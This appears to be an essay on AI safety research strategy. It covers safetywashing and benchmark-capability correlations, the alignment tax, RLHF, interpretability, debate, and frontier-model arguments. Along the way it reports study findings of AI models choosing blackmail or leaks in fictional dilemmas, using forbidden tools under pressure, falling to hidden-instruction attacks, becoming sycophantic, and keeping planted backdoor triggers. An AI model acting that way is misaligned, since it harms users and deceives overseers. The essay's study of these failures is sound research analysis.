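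Another check is to compare models from the same developer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's lives, includes several such pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

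*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, has more data on developers. They tested up to 22 models and later expanded some tests to about 40 models from 12 developers. They measured capability with questions from MMLU and GPQA. For one safety measure, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information.

The correlation between capability and avoiding these actions was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and +0.59 among eight OpenAI models, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These groups are tiny, and four models will fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24. But individual models with similar capability scores also differed greatly. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided the harmful action in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

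After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in this measure, and more than half in a jailbreak test. They don't claim that the developers' methods caused the differences, partly because MMLU and GPQA don't test how well a model can act as an agent. Even so, these results make it hard to conclude that a model's capability determines how safely it behaves.

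### How far the score moves

Ren and colleagues had looked at the slope as well as the correlation. A reader objected that the two overlap. For a straight line fitted to the data,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capability scores),

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the capability scores stay the same, the slope adds only one thing to the correlation, which is how widely the safety scores vary. The reader suggested reporting that variation directly, or else reporting the slope alone, since a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability.

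One of the study's co-authors, speaking only personally, largely agreed. The team hadn't thought closely about which measure to use, and chose correlations mainly to have a standard one for every benchmark.

Two benchmarks can have the same correlation with capability but differ in how many points scores rise as models become more capable, and this difference can matter a great deal when judging a project. Suppose both benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, but safety scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first and 15 on the second. A model one standard deviation more capable would then typically score 1.6 points higher on the first and 12 points higher on the second. If a technique adds 5 points on each, matching it through capability alone would take a model about three standard deviations more capable on the first benchmark, but less than half a standard deviation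 on the second. The technique's gain is therefore impressive on the first benchmark but unremarkable on the second.

The author replied similarly that if scores barely vary between models of very different ability, a method aimed at safety will usually stand out. The author added that this isn't always true, and that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

One such reason is that the test is too easy. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't rank those models against each other. They then averaged the results over three prompts, and no model had a perfect score.

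### Small samples and changing models

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with success at ordinary work, using 40 simulated retail tasks, and found a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 across 21 models. In these samples, more knowledgeable models tended to do better at the retail tasks and behave worse in the fictional scenarios.

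The second result is shaky. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero. When the team added 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Among the new models alone it was +0.07. (The figure of −0.45 given earlier for the original models comes from rescaling the capability scores to fit the larger group.)

The change in correlation between older and newer models could be due to chance, as its interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so it doesn't show that capability and bad behaviour are no longer linked in newer models. Before collecting the last 13 models, the team predicted that the overall correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation did fall within that range, but its interval included −0.44.

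The contrast between the two measures is firmer than the blackmail result alone. Among the 20 models with both scores, the correlations were +0.60 and −0.41, a gap of about 1.0. The gap was still at least 0.9 after leaving out any one model or developer. But the team didn't run the retail tasks on the added models, so the contrast might not hold for them.

A smaller sample produced a more misleading correlation. The audit included R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is safe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive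 or negative.

An old correlation may be misleading, either because the true relationship has changed as developers built new kinds of models or because the original figure was partly luck. Testing more models reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't solve the problem of a changed relationship, because many of the extra models will be old. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which made their result less likely to be luck than a comparison of seven, but all 26 are now more than two years old.

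### A low correlation doesn't make a good benchmark

Ren and colleagues accept that a low capabilities correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that scored models by the first letter of their names would probably have a low correlation too.

R-Judge is a more realistic example. One way to score it is by specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless. Specificity had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, so it would look separate from capability by Ren and colleagues' standard. But a model that labeled every record harmless would get a perfect score. R-Judge's official score has the opposite fault, because a model that labeled every record unsafe would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

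A model can also get a good safety score because it is too incapable to do harm, rather than because it has good judgement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates the two in eight AI models that operate phones. General performance had a correlation of 0.91 with how often a model produced a relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with how often it chose the safe action when it did. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 53.0% and 52.8% on ordinary phone tasks, but when they produced a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

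AgentHarm's main score counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. In the 2026 audit, the safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on GPQA. A before-and-after test could go wrong in the same way. If a technique damaged an agent's ability to use tools, the agent's AgentHarm score would improve, and only a separate test of ordinary tasks would reveal why.

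Many benchmarks don't include that separate test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and found that 24 reported only safety. They point out that this allows a system to appear safer by being made less capable, which is the reverse of the usual safetywashing.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep an agent's capability from affecting its score. In each of 5,874 tasks, an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that would both do the job. Instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or a shortage of money. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool, which takes almost no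 skill because the tool needs no input.

OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Across 12 models, the correlation between safety and general capability was about 0.10. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.5 to +0.6, so this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The capability measure is also awkward because Sehwag and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark.

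The forbidden tool's name made a large difference, which is a more worrying result for anyone relying on a single safety score. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini used it in 59.3% of tasks, up from 15.8%, although the warnings about its effects were the same.

Different safety benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, but on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the attacks succeeded against both every time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

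Overall agreement, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The result probably exaggerates the disagreement a little, because one benchmark could barely rank the models. Ten of the 11 models with complete results had no successful attacks on it. But the reversals between AgentHarm and AgentDojo are too large to dismiss. A funder who wants to know a project's safety gain therefore has to say which kind of safety they mean, and check that the project hasn't made another kind worse.

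Even a valid gain on a good benchmark may be hard to translate into less harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. They found that 81% covered only known risks and 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, which look like similar results. But the hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Per million requests of all kinds, the model would answer about 11 about self-harm and 69 hateful ones. A technique that removed one percentage point of failures from each category would prevent nearly three times as many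 harmful answers in the second. (How bad each answer would be is a separate question.)

### When successful research ties safety to scale

Ren and colleagues want benchmarks with a low capabilities correlation, but they also want techniques that tie safety to scale. These goals conflict over time. If such a technique works and every developer adopts it, the benchmark's correlation with capabilities will rise. Someone who measured it afterwards would find it as high as a science exam's, and might conclude that the research behind the benchmark had been capabilities research all along.

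A correlation between benchmark scores and capability across models doesn't show what caused it. GPQA tracks capability because it consists of science questions. A test of refusals might come to track capability because safety researchers found a training method that works especially well on large models. To check whether the method was responsible, someone would have to train a large model without it and see whether the model still refused.

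The claim that "scale solves this problem" may be true only as long as developers keep using a particular technique. Similarly, large ships carry more lifeboats than small ones because the rules require it. A shipping company that looked only at the correlation might think it could ignore the rules and just build larger ships.

The conflict mostly disappears if the correlation is used to choose future work rather than to judge past work. Ren and colleagues say that once a widely adopted technique has tied robustness to capability, researchers can move on to other problems. On this reading, the same project could be an excellent choice one year and a poor one three years later. But a funder who wants to credit the original researchers would need either a record of the correlation from before developers adopted their technique or a test on a fixed model.

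### Should safety researchers leave some problems to scale?

Ren and colleagues' broader advice is to concentrate on safety problems that more capable models will still have. A good argument for this is that if next year's models will fix a problem anyway, a researcher who works on it this year gains a year at most, and could have worked on something that nobody else was going to fix. The 2024 team also worried that if AI systems start to do most AI research, safety researchers may have little time and a small share of the computing power, which they shouldn't use on goals that amount to making models smarter.

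The advice works best for problems that get worse as models improve. Among the 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), newer ones had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Nobody would expect scale alone to make a model worse at breaking into computers. The advice may also work well for hidden instructions, since every AgentDojo attack succeeded against three of the most capable models in Li and colleagues' comparison.

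A high correlation between capability and safety scores is a weak reason to abandon all research on a safety problem. It shows that more capable models get better safety scores, but not that the scores will become good enough. Suppose a system fails in 20% of dangerous situations and each new, more capable generation halves the failure rate. The rank correlation between capability and safety is perfect, but it would take 18 generations to get below one failure in a million. If developers give the system control of something important after three generations, it will still fail in 2.5% of dangerous situations.

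The prediction that scale will solve a problem also depends on who is working on the problem now. Capabilities researchers have a strong reason to reduce factual errors, which customers notice, but less reason to fix a fault that customers rarely see. If safety researchers have been dealing with such a fault in each new model, the correlation may be high because of their work, and it could fall if they stopped.

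Ren and colleagues do require that the benchmark meaningfully capture the safety property in question. That condition will often be hard to meet, given how much the newer studies disagree about which models are safe. Scores on a poor test of honesty could keep rising while models became better at hiding their lies.

A high correlation is a good reason to ask why a problem needs safety researchers, but a project on that problem can still be justified. It might need to reach a much lower failure rate than scaling will achieve in time, or provide a fix that developers would otherwise have no incentive to make. A low or negative correlation is a reason to give a problem higher priority, but researchers still have to ask whether the problem matters and whether they can do anything about it.

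## Techniques that improve safety and capability together

Some of the best-known safety techniques also make models more useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them. People who worry that developers will ignore safety research will see this as an advantage, while people who worry about the pace of AI progress will see it as a side effect to avoid. Both groups can be right about the same technique, because the first is considering a developer's costs and the second is considering the effect on the whole field.

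### The tax and the externality

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned. Researchers who train language models usually measure only the loss in performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. If it rises from 80 to 84, the tax is −4 points, which means the model performed better on general tests after safety training.

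Some definitions exclude a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a loss of reasoning ability as a tax but a gain as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems better, since experiments can test whether a loss occurs.

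The capabilities externality is a different quantity because it includes what happens to everyone else's models. The two can come in various combinations:

| Example | Tax for the developer | Capabilities externality |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory finds a training method that makes chatbots safer and more helpful, and publishes it | Negative: customers prefer the new chatbot | Positive: rivals' chatbots improve too |
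| A bank blocks a trick that made its chatbot reveal other people's balances | Negative: the bank can now launch the service | Close to zero |
| A laboratory holds back a finished model for three months of safety tests | Positive: it loses three months of sales | Close to zero |
| A laboratory pays for a costly study of its model's inner workings, and a rival uses the findings to design a more efficient model | Positive: the study costs more than it earns | Positive |

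A laboratory that adopts a technique after ten others have done so gets the full benefit of a negative tax but adds almost nothing to what the field can do. A negative tax is therefore a reason to look for an externality, not a measure of its size.

### The case for techniques that pay

The argument for seeking negative taxes assumes that companies and investors will keep competing to build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, because they stand to make enormous sums from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika assume much the same thing when they argue for avoiding externalities.

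*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises an economic model, by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, in which each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, and spending on performance helps the developer keep up with its rivals. A developer with rivals therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than it would without them.

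Developers already accept some safety tax when they test models before release and train them to refuse some requests from paying customers, and laws could make them do more. But the developers who care least about safety will probably accept the least, and they may be the ones who matter most. If a safety technique also improves the product, even they have a reason to use it. Supporters therefore prefer such a negative tax to a zero tax, which other writers had treated as the best possible case.

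The argument also depends on such techniques existing. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists about a dozen areas that might produce them, including factual accuracy, instruction following, interpretability and the supervision of very capable models. Its most prominent example is training on human feedback. The list is meant to help people choose projects, though, and most of the entries are open questions with no measured benefit to safety or capability.

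Suppose five developers are building strong AI. Technique U removes 5 units of risk from any developer's system but makes the system slower, so only one developer adopts it. Technique V removes 2 units and makes the system better, so all five adopt it. On average, U removes 1 unit of risk per developer and V removes 2. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, V still removes 2 units, while U removes none because that developer hasn't adopted it.

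One objection is that V spreads because it makes AI better, and better AI brings the dangerous kind closer. If V adds 0.5 units of capability and U adds none, V still has a higher average net value than U when the exchange rate X is below 2. If only the least careful developer matters, that threshold rises to 4. Wide adoption therefore makes a dual-purpose technique easier to justify, but someone who puts X at 10 should still reject V.

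Speeding up AI capabilities matters less the closer a technique comes to solving the whole safety problem. Supporters imagine an ideal technique that removes the existential risk from AI and is so useful that nobody can compete without it. Such a technique would leave little to prepare for, so losing some preparation time would hardly matter. Nobody has a technique like that, and the lost time still matters when a technique solves only part of the problem.

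When today's safety techniques make models more capable (a "negative alignment tax"), that doesn't show that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. Even if every current safety technique improved the product, the fastest way to build extremely powerful AI could still produce a dangerous system.

### Keeping the gain and dropping the safety

Suppose an AI agent thinks through the consequences before each important action. It can check whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it will hurt anyone. A safety researcher might invent this technique for the sake of the last check. The technique as a whole makes the agent more capable, but the safety check has a small positive tax, because a developer can save a little time by running only the first two checks.

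A technique is separable if a developer can use the part that improves capability without the part that improves safety. In an inseparable technique, the same step improves both, so a developer can't get one improvement without the other. The adoption argument works only for inseparable techniques, or for separable ones where removing the safety part isn't worth the effort.

The choice of baseline can hide the tax that safety training imposes. Suppose customers rate an untrained model at 50, a model trained only to be helpful at 80, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless at 77. The full training's tax, or drop in rating, is −27 compared with the untrained model but 3 compared with the helpful-only model, so a developer who cares only about sales will skip the harmlessness training.

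In theory, a developer who could build any possible system would never get a more useful one by adding a safety requirement, because the requirement can only rule out designs. Negative taxes exist because developers haven't found the best designs, and safety researchers sometimes find a better one first. A negative tax may therefore disappear once someone finds an equally useful method without the safety benefit.

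Versions of the criterion differ in which of these techniques they accept. A rule against externalities excludes nearly all inseparable techniques, because the capability gain is part of how they work. It may allow a separable one if the team tests only the safety part, even though other people can later use the rest. A funder who ranks projects by the ratio of safety gain to capability gain will accept an inseparable technique only if that ratio is high, while one who uses net value might accept it if enough developers will adopt it. Someone who looks only at the safety score will accept any technique that raises it.

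The strict rule favours techniques that developers have no commercial reason to use, so its supporters have to rely more on regulation or conscientious companies to get those techniques adopted.

### Training on human feedback

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case. Ouyang et al. (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to follow written instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT was also more truthful and less toxic.

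On some standard language tests, however, the training made the model slightly worse. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the original pretraining. The alignment tax was therefore small and positive on the tests, but strongly negative when measured by what customers want. Christiano counts usefulness as a capability and Hendrycks says he doesn't equate the two, so they could assign different values of C to the same results.

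*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that the training's effect on capability depended on model size. Small models did much worse on many tests after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained only the question, and about as well as before when it also included worked examples. One explanation is that the training mostly helped the larger models show abilities they already had. If so, a test without worked examples would overstate how much capability the technique added.

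The safety and capability benefits of training on human feedback seem partly separable. A model that understands what its user meant is both easier to control and more useful, and it would be hard to get one benefit without the other. But a developer could tell the people comparing answers to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The resulting model would probably be at least as popular, since users often complain about refusals. All the major laboratories now train on human feedback, which supports the adoption argument, but the commercial incentive applies to only part of what safety researchers wanted from it.

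After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for starting a race. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, published a defence two months later. He argued that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals use the same machinery. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He believed that avoiding RLHF would only have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. He compared avoiding it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

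One commenter replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. The disagreement shrank once the commenter explained that the $10 billion was 2–5% of a yearly total of perhaps $200–500 billion. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later without the ChatGPT release, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

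These guesses are about the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show how much of the effect came from human feedback. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. Another user had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback, and the commenter thought this explained why it was such a poor product. Others blamed low-quality training data. The Bing example is weak evidence either way, because it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained one chatbot.

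If Christiano is right that example answers would have done nearly as well, the technique's benefit to developers and its acceleration of AI were both small. The direct safety gain was probably small too, since example answers would have delivered most of it. The main benefit would then be, as he claimed, that researchers could start sooner on the harder problems. If the commenter is right, the technique removed a real obstacle to selling AI, and both the benefit to developers and the acceleration were large.

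Christiano wanted each project on human feedback to address a failure that matters, which is a stricter standard than whether users like the model more. He didn't claim that all progress on human feedback is progress on alignment.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Their tools usually don't change the network, so its scores on general tests stay the same. Hendrycks has denied that this research measurably improves capabilities, and he treats it as less tied to capabilities than many other areas of safety work.

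Other researchers say that interpretability findings have inspired new architectures. Interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect when a sequence has appeared before and copy what came next. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer architecture, used tests based on this behaviour to work out what earlier alternatives lacked. They still had to invent the new design, and they might have found the weakness some other way, so it's hard to say how much credit interpretability deserves.

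Hendrycks and these critics could both be right. A before-and-after test measures whether a tool improves the model it is used on. The critics are asking whether a published idea shortened somebody else's search for a better model, which a benchmark can't measure. To estimate that effect, a funder would have to trace who used the idea and guess how long they would have taken without it.

Interpretability has mostly been an expense for developers, although they might also use it to find out why a model keeps failing at a task. Some interpretability researchers have stopped trying to explain neural networks completely and now work on more limited tools that could help with safety sooner.

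This change may reduce the externality. A rival would probably learn less about how to build a better model from a tool that warns of a model's hidden intentions than from a full account of the model's mechanisms. But a full account might also have improved safety more, so the new direction could have a better ratio of safety gains to capability gains but a smaller total benefit.

### Debate and scalable oversight

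In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. This is meant to let the judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 difficult answers and gets 700 of the marks right alone, but 850 right after listening to debates. A developer then trains a model on the marks made after the debates. Because half as many marks are mistaken, the model gets less practice at writing answers that only look right, and it also gets better at the questions. The same 150 corrections produce both effects, so debate is one of the clearer examples of a technique whose safety and capability benefits are inseparable.

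One of the projects Christiano finds most exciting is training AI to answer more accurately where people can't easily judge the answers. Hendrycks counts accuracy as a capability, so he might call the same project capabilities research. If the model could already produce the right answer but gave the one the judge would like, better supervision has made it more honest. If it couldn't, the training has taught it something new. A team could check which is the case by asking the questions without any reward for pleasing the judge, much as MASK does for simpler facts.

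In 2023, OpenAI researchers reported that closer supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved performance. They trained one AI checker on whether the final answers to mathematics problems were correct, and another on people's judgements of each step. Each checker then chose among many attempted solutions to a problem. The checker trained on final answers chose a correct solution 72% of the time, and the one trained on steps did so 78% of the time. The researchers hoped that rewarding steps people endorse would also keep a model's reasoning easier to follow.

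That commercial advantage may not have lasted. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that laboratories have since greatly expanded training that rewards outcomes. When a computer can check the answers, developers seem able to improve models without paying people to judge every step. Better supervision probably has more commercial value in areas such as business strategy, where no computer can check the answer and people may struggle to notice that a model is misleading them.

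The gains from oversight techniques have been fairly modest so far. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews experiments in which stronger debaters made AI judges only slightly more accurate and weak supervisors brought out only part of a strong model's ability. Supervision also became less successful as the gap in ability between supervisor and model grew. Since common oversight benchmarks mostly track the model's own ability, a team that claims to have slowed this decline should report how accurate the supervisor is.

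### Recent measurements of the tax

The size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The average score fell by 0.55 on extracting information, too little to distinguish from no change. It fell by 3.52 on producing JSON, a structured data format, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The average loss across the three tasks, about 11, is not close to the loss on any of them.

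The worst losses tended to come on tasks whose format differed from the training examples, with exceptions. The model had no direct examples of extraction but hardly got worse at it, and it got worse at JSON despite 171 related examples. A developer who tested only extraction would conclude that the training had not reduced the model's capabilities.

For models that reason at length before answering, the evidence up to 2025 mostly pointed to a positive safety tax, meaning that safety training reduced general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes an experiment comparing two sets of safety examples, where the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Researchers have since tried several remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions using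 safety examples with shorter reasoning and leaving the parts of the model most important for reasoning unchanged. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* adjusts each step of safety training so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't affect general performance.

A smaller loss of capability isn't an improvement if the method also provides less safety. Suppose method A reduces general ability by 3 points and raises refusals of harmful requests to 90%, while method B reduces it by 1 point and raises them to 80%. We can't tell which is better until B also reaches 90%, and by then its total loss may be 4 points. Canale recommends comparing methods this way, by the capability lost in reaching a fixed level of safety.

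Training a model in a useful skill can also make it less aligned. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways to prevent this. In one experiment, they trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user suggested an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation that wasn't in the examples. It also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even on questions it could answer correctly when asked directly.

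Azarbal and colleagues tried to counteract this with a small set of examples in which the model corrects a user about a capital city. Adding these to the training data wasn't enough to prevent the problem. In a second experiment, giving more weight to a similar set of good examples helped but reduced performance on the main task. A simple penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on the good examples worked better than several more complex methods. They found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment.

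This is decent evidence that the trade-off is hard to avoid when good examples are scarce, but the experiments used small models and data with an obvious bias, and results in the mathematics experiment varied widely between runs. The second experiment is an odd test of capability, because the "skill" was giving harmful medical advice and the aim was to stop the model from behaving badly on other subjects.

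*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that the training itself can require little data. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. They then matched that result with just 3 million tokens in which the model instead gives thoughtful advice to users facing their own dilemmas.

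Kutasov and colleagues measured alignment, so these results don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or coding. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it evidently considers their drawbacks, taken together, acceptable. That isn't much evidence about whether a company that cares less about safety would accept them.

### How the required tax may change

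A technique that pays today may not be enough for the systems of the future. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax needed to keep a technology safe as something that changes with its capability. He measures safety and capability by the total investment in each. If a technology needs 10 units of safety investment for every 100 units of capability investment, the required tax is 10%. (A developer could pay this tax without any loss in its model's test scores.)

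Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders know how to work with fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. In computer security, by contrast, new technology keeps creating openings for attackers, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems fall between the two and require a large effort at first and a smaller one indefinitely.

Suppose a technology needs 1 unit of safety investment by the time capability investment reaches 100 units, 300 by 1,000, and 1,000 by 10,000. The required safety investment rises from 1% of capability investment to 30%, then falls to 10%. As capability investment grows from 100 to 1,000 units, the field has to add 299 units of safety work alongside 900 units of capability work. That is about 33 units for every 100, compared with 1 for every 100 before.

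Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of this peak in the safety tax matters most for whether developers can coordinate to meet it, though a sudden or long peak would also make coordination harder. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as clever as people have limited ways to threaten humanity's survival, and that by the time far stronger ones arrive, researchers will probably have worked out much of what they need. In between, AI might automate capabilities research faster than safety research, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. He isn't very confident in this picture.

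If he's roughly right, negative taxes on current models are weak evidence about the period that matters most. Cars may be a useful comparison. Early manufacturers had to make cars less dangerous before anyone would find them useful, but many drivers disliked seat belts when governments first required them. AI developers could likewise run out of safety improvements that also make models more useful, just as the required tax rises. Research that lowers the future peak in the tax might also have no effect on today's models, in which case a before-and-after test would not detect its benefit.

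Early measurements of how the alignment tax changes with model size were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that large models lost little ability when a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Anthropic's work on human feedback found the largest taxes in small models. Canale has started to measure how much effort it takes to reach a fixed level of safety as models grow, and assumes that this effort is proportional to N^α, where N is the model's size. The effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1, but safety takes a growing share of the budget if α is above 1.

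For one family of text classifiers, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For chat-sized models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the corresponding exponent, α, was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. However, α rose towards 1 among the largest of these models, and the results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify. In another test, Canale planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes.

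Canale doesn't claim that these results apply to frontier models, and he shows why extrapolating from small ones can be misleading. Suppose the effort needed to prevent ordinary harmful answers grows as N^0.5, where N is model size, and the effort needed to prevent deception grows as N^1.2 but starts out a thousand times smaller. Preventing deception will take more effort than preventing ordinary harmful answers only once models are about 19,000 times larger. Until well into that growth, a researcher who measured total effort would see it falling relative to model size.

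## Whether safety research needs more capable models

Canale warns that small models can mislead researchers about large ones. If so, some researchers have to study large ones. Some developers argue that people who care about safety should also build them. If they're right, training a more capable model can count as safety work, even though its first effect is to raise general capabilities.

### The case for working at the frontier

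The best-known version of this argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives it as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic thinks safety researchers need "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones of their time, for four reasons:

- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and it's hard to make progress on them without such systems.
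- Some safety methods work only on large models. Debate is one example.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of it.

Anthropic adds that researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need the model itself, and that using another company's model over the internet isn't enough.

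Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim the same year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that discussing safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. That is a demanding condition, because it requires more safety progress than a better model brings with it. OpenAI's record is weak evidence that the safety work needed strong models, since a company with some of the best models will naturally do much of its work on them.

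*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts these statements with Altman's efforts to expand the supply of AI chips, which it describes as probably the purest way to boost capabilities. More chips speed up anyone's research, whether or not it concerns safety.

Anthropic was more open about the downside. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with models far behind everyone else's. As a compromise, it kept most of its capabilities research unpublished. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

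*The Checklist*, a later essay from inside Anthropic, says that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority for the current period, within safety constraints that could be very demanding. The argument for studying large models has by this point become an argument for keeping up with competitors. Andy Matuschak objects in his notes on *Core views on AI safety* that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company doesn't explain how it would resist them.

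### If others will build the models anyway

In their original argument, Hendrycks and Mazeika assume that other people will advance capabilities whatever safety researchers do. If so, one more developer does less harm but also less good, because researchers would soon have had a model as capable as that developer's anyway.

The benefit may be smaller still. Suppose researchers can study a certain kind of deception only in models that reach level 50 on some ability scale, and models become dangerous at level 80. Without the careful laboratory, the field reaches level 50 in four years and level 80 in seven, which leaves three years for the research. If the laboratory speeds everyone up by a year, the field reaches those levels in three and six years. Researchers still have three years to study the deception, but they lose a year of preparation that didn't need the stronger model.

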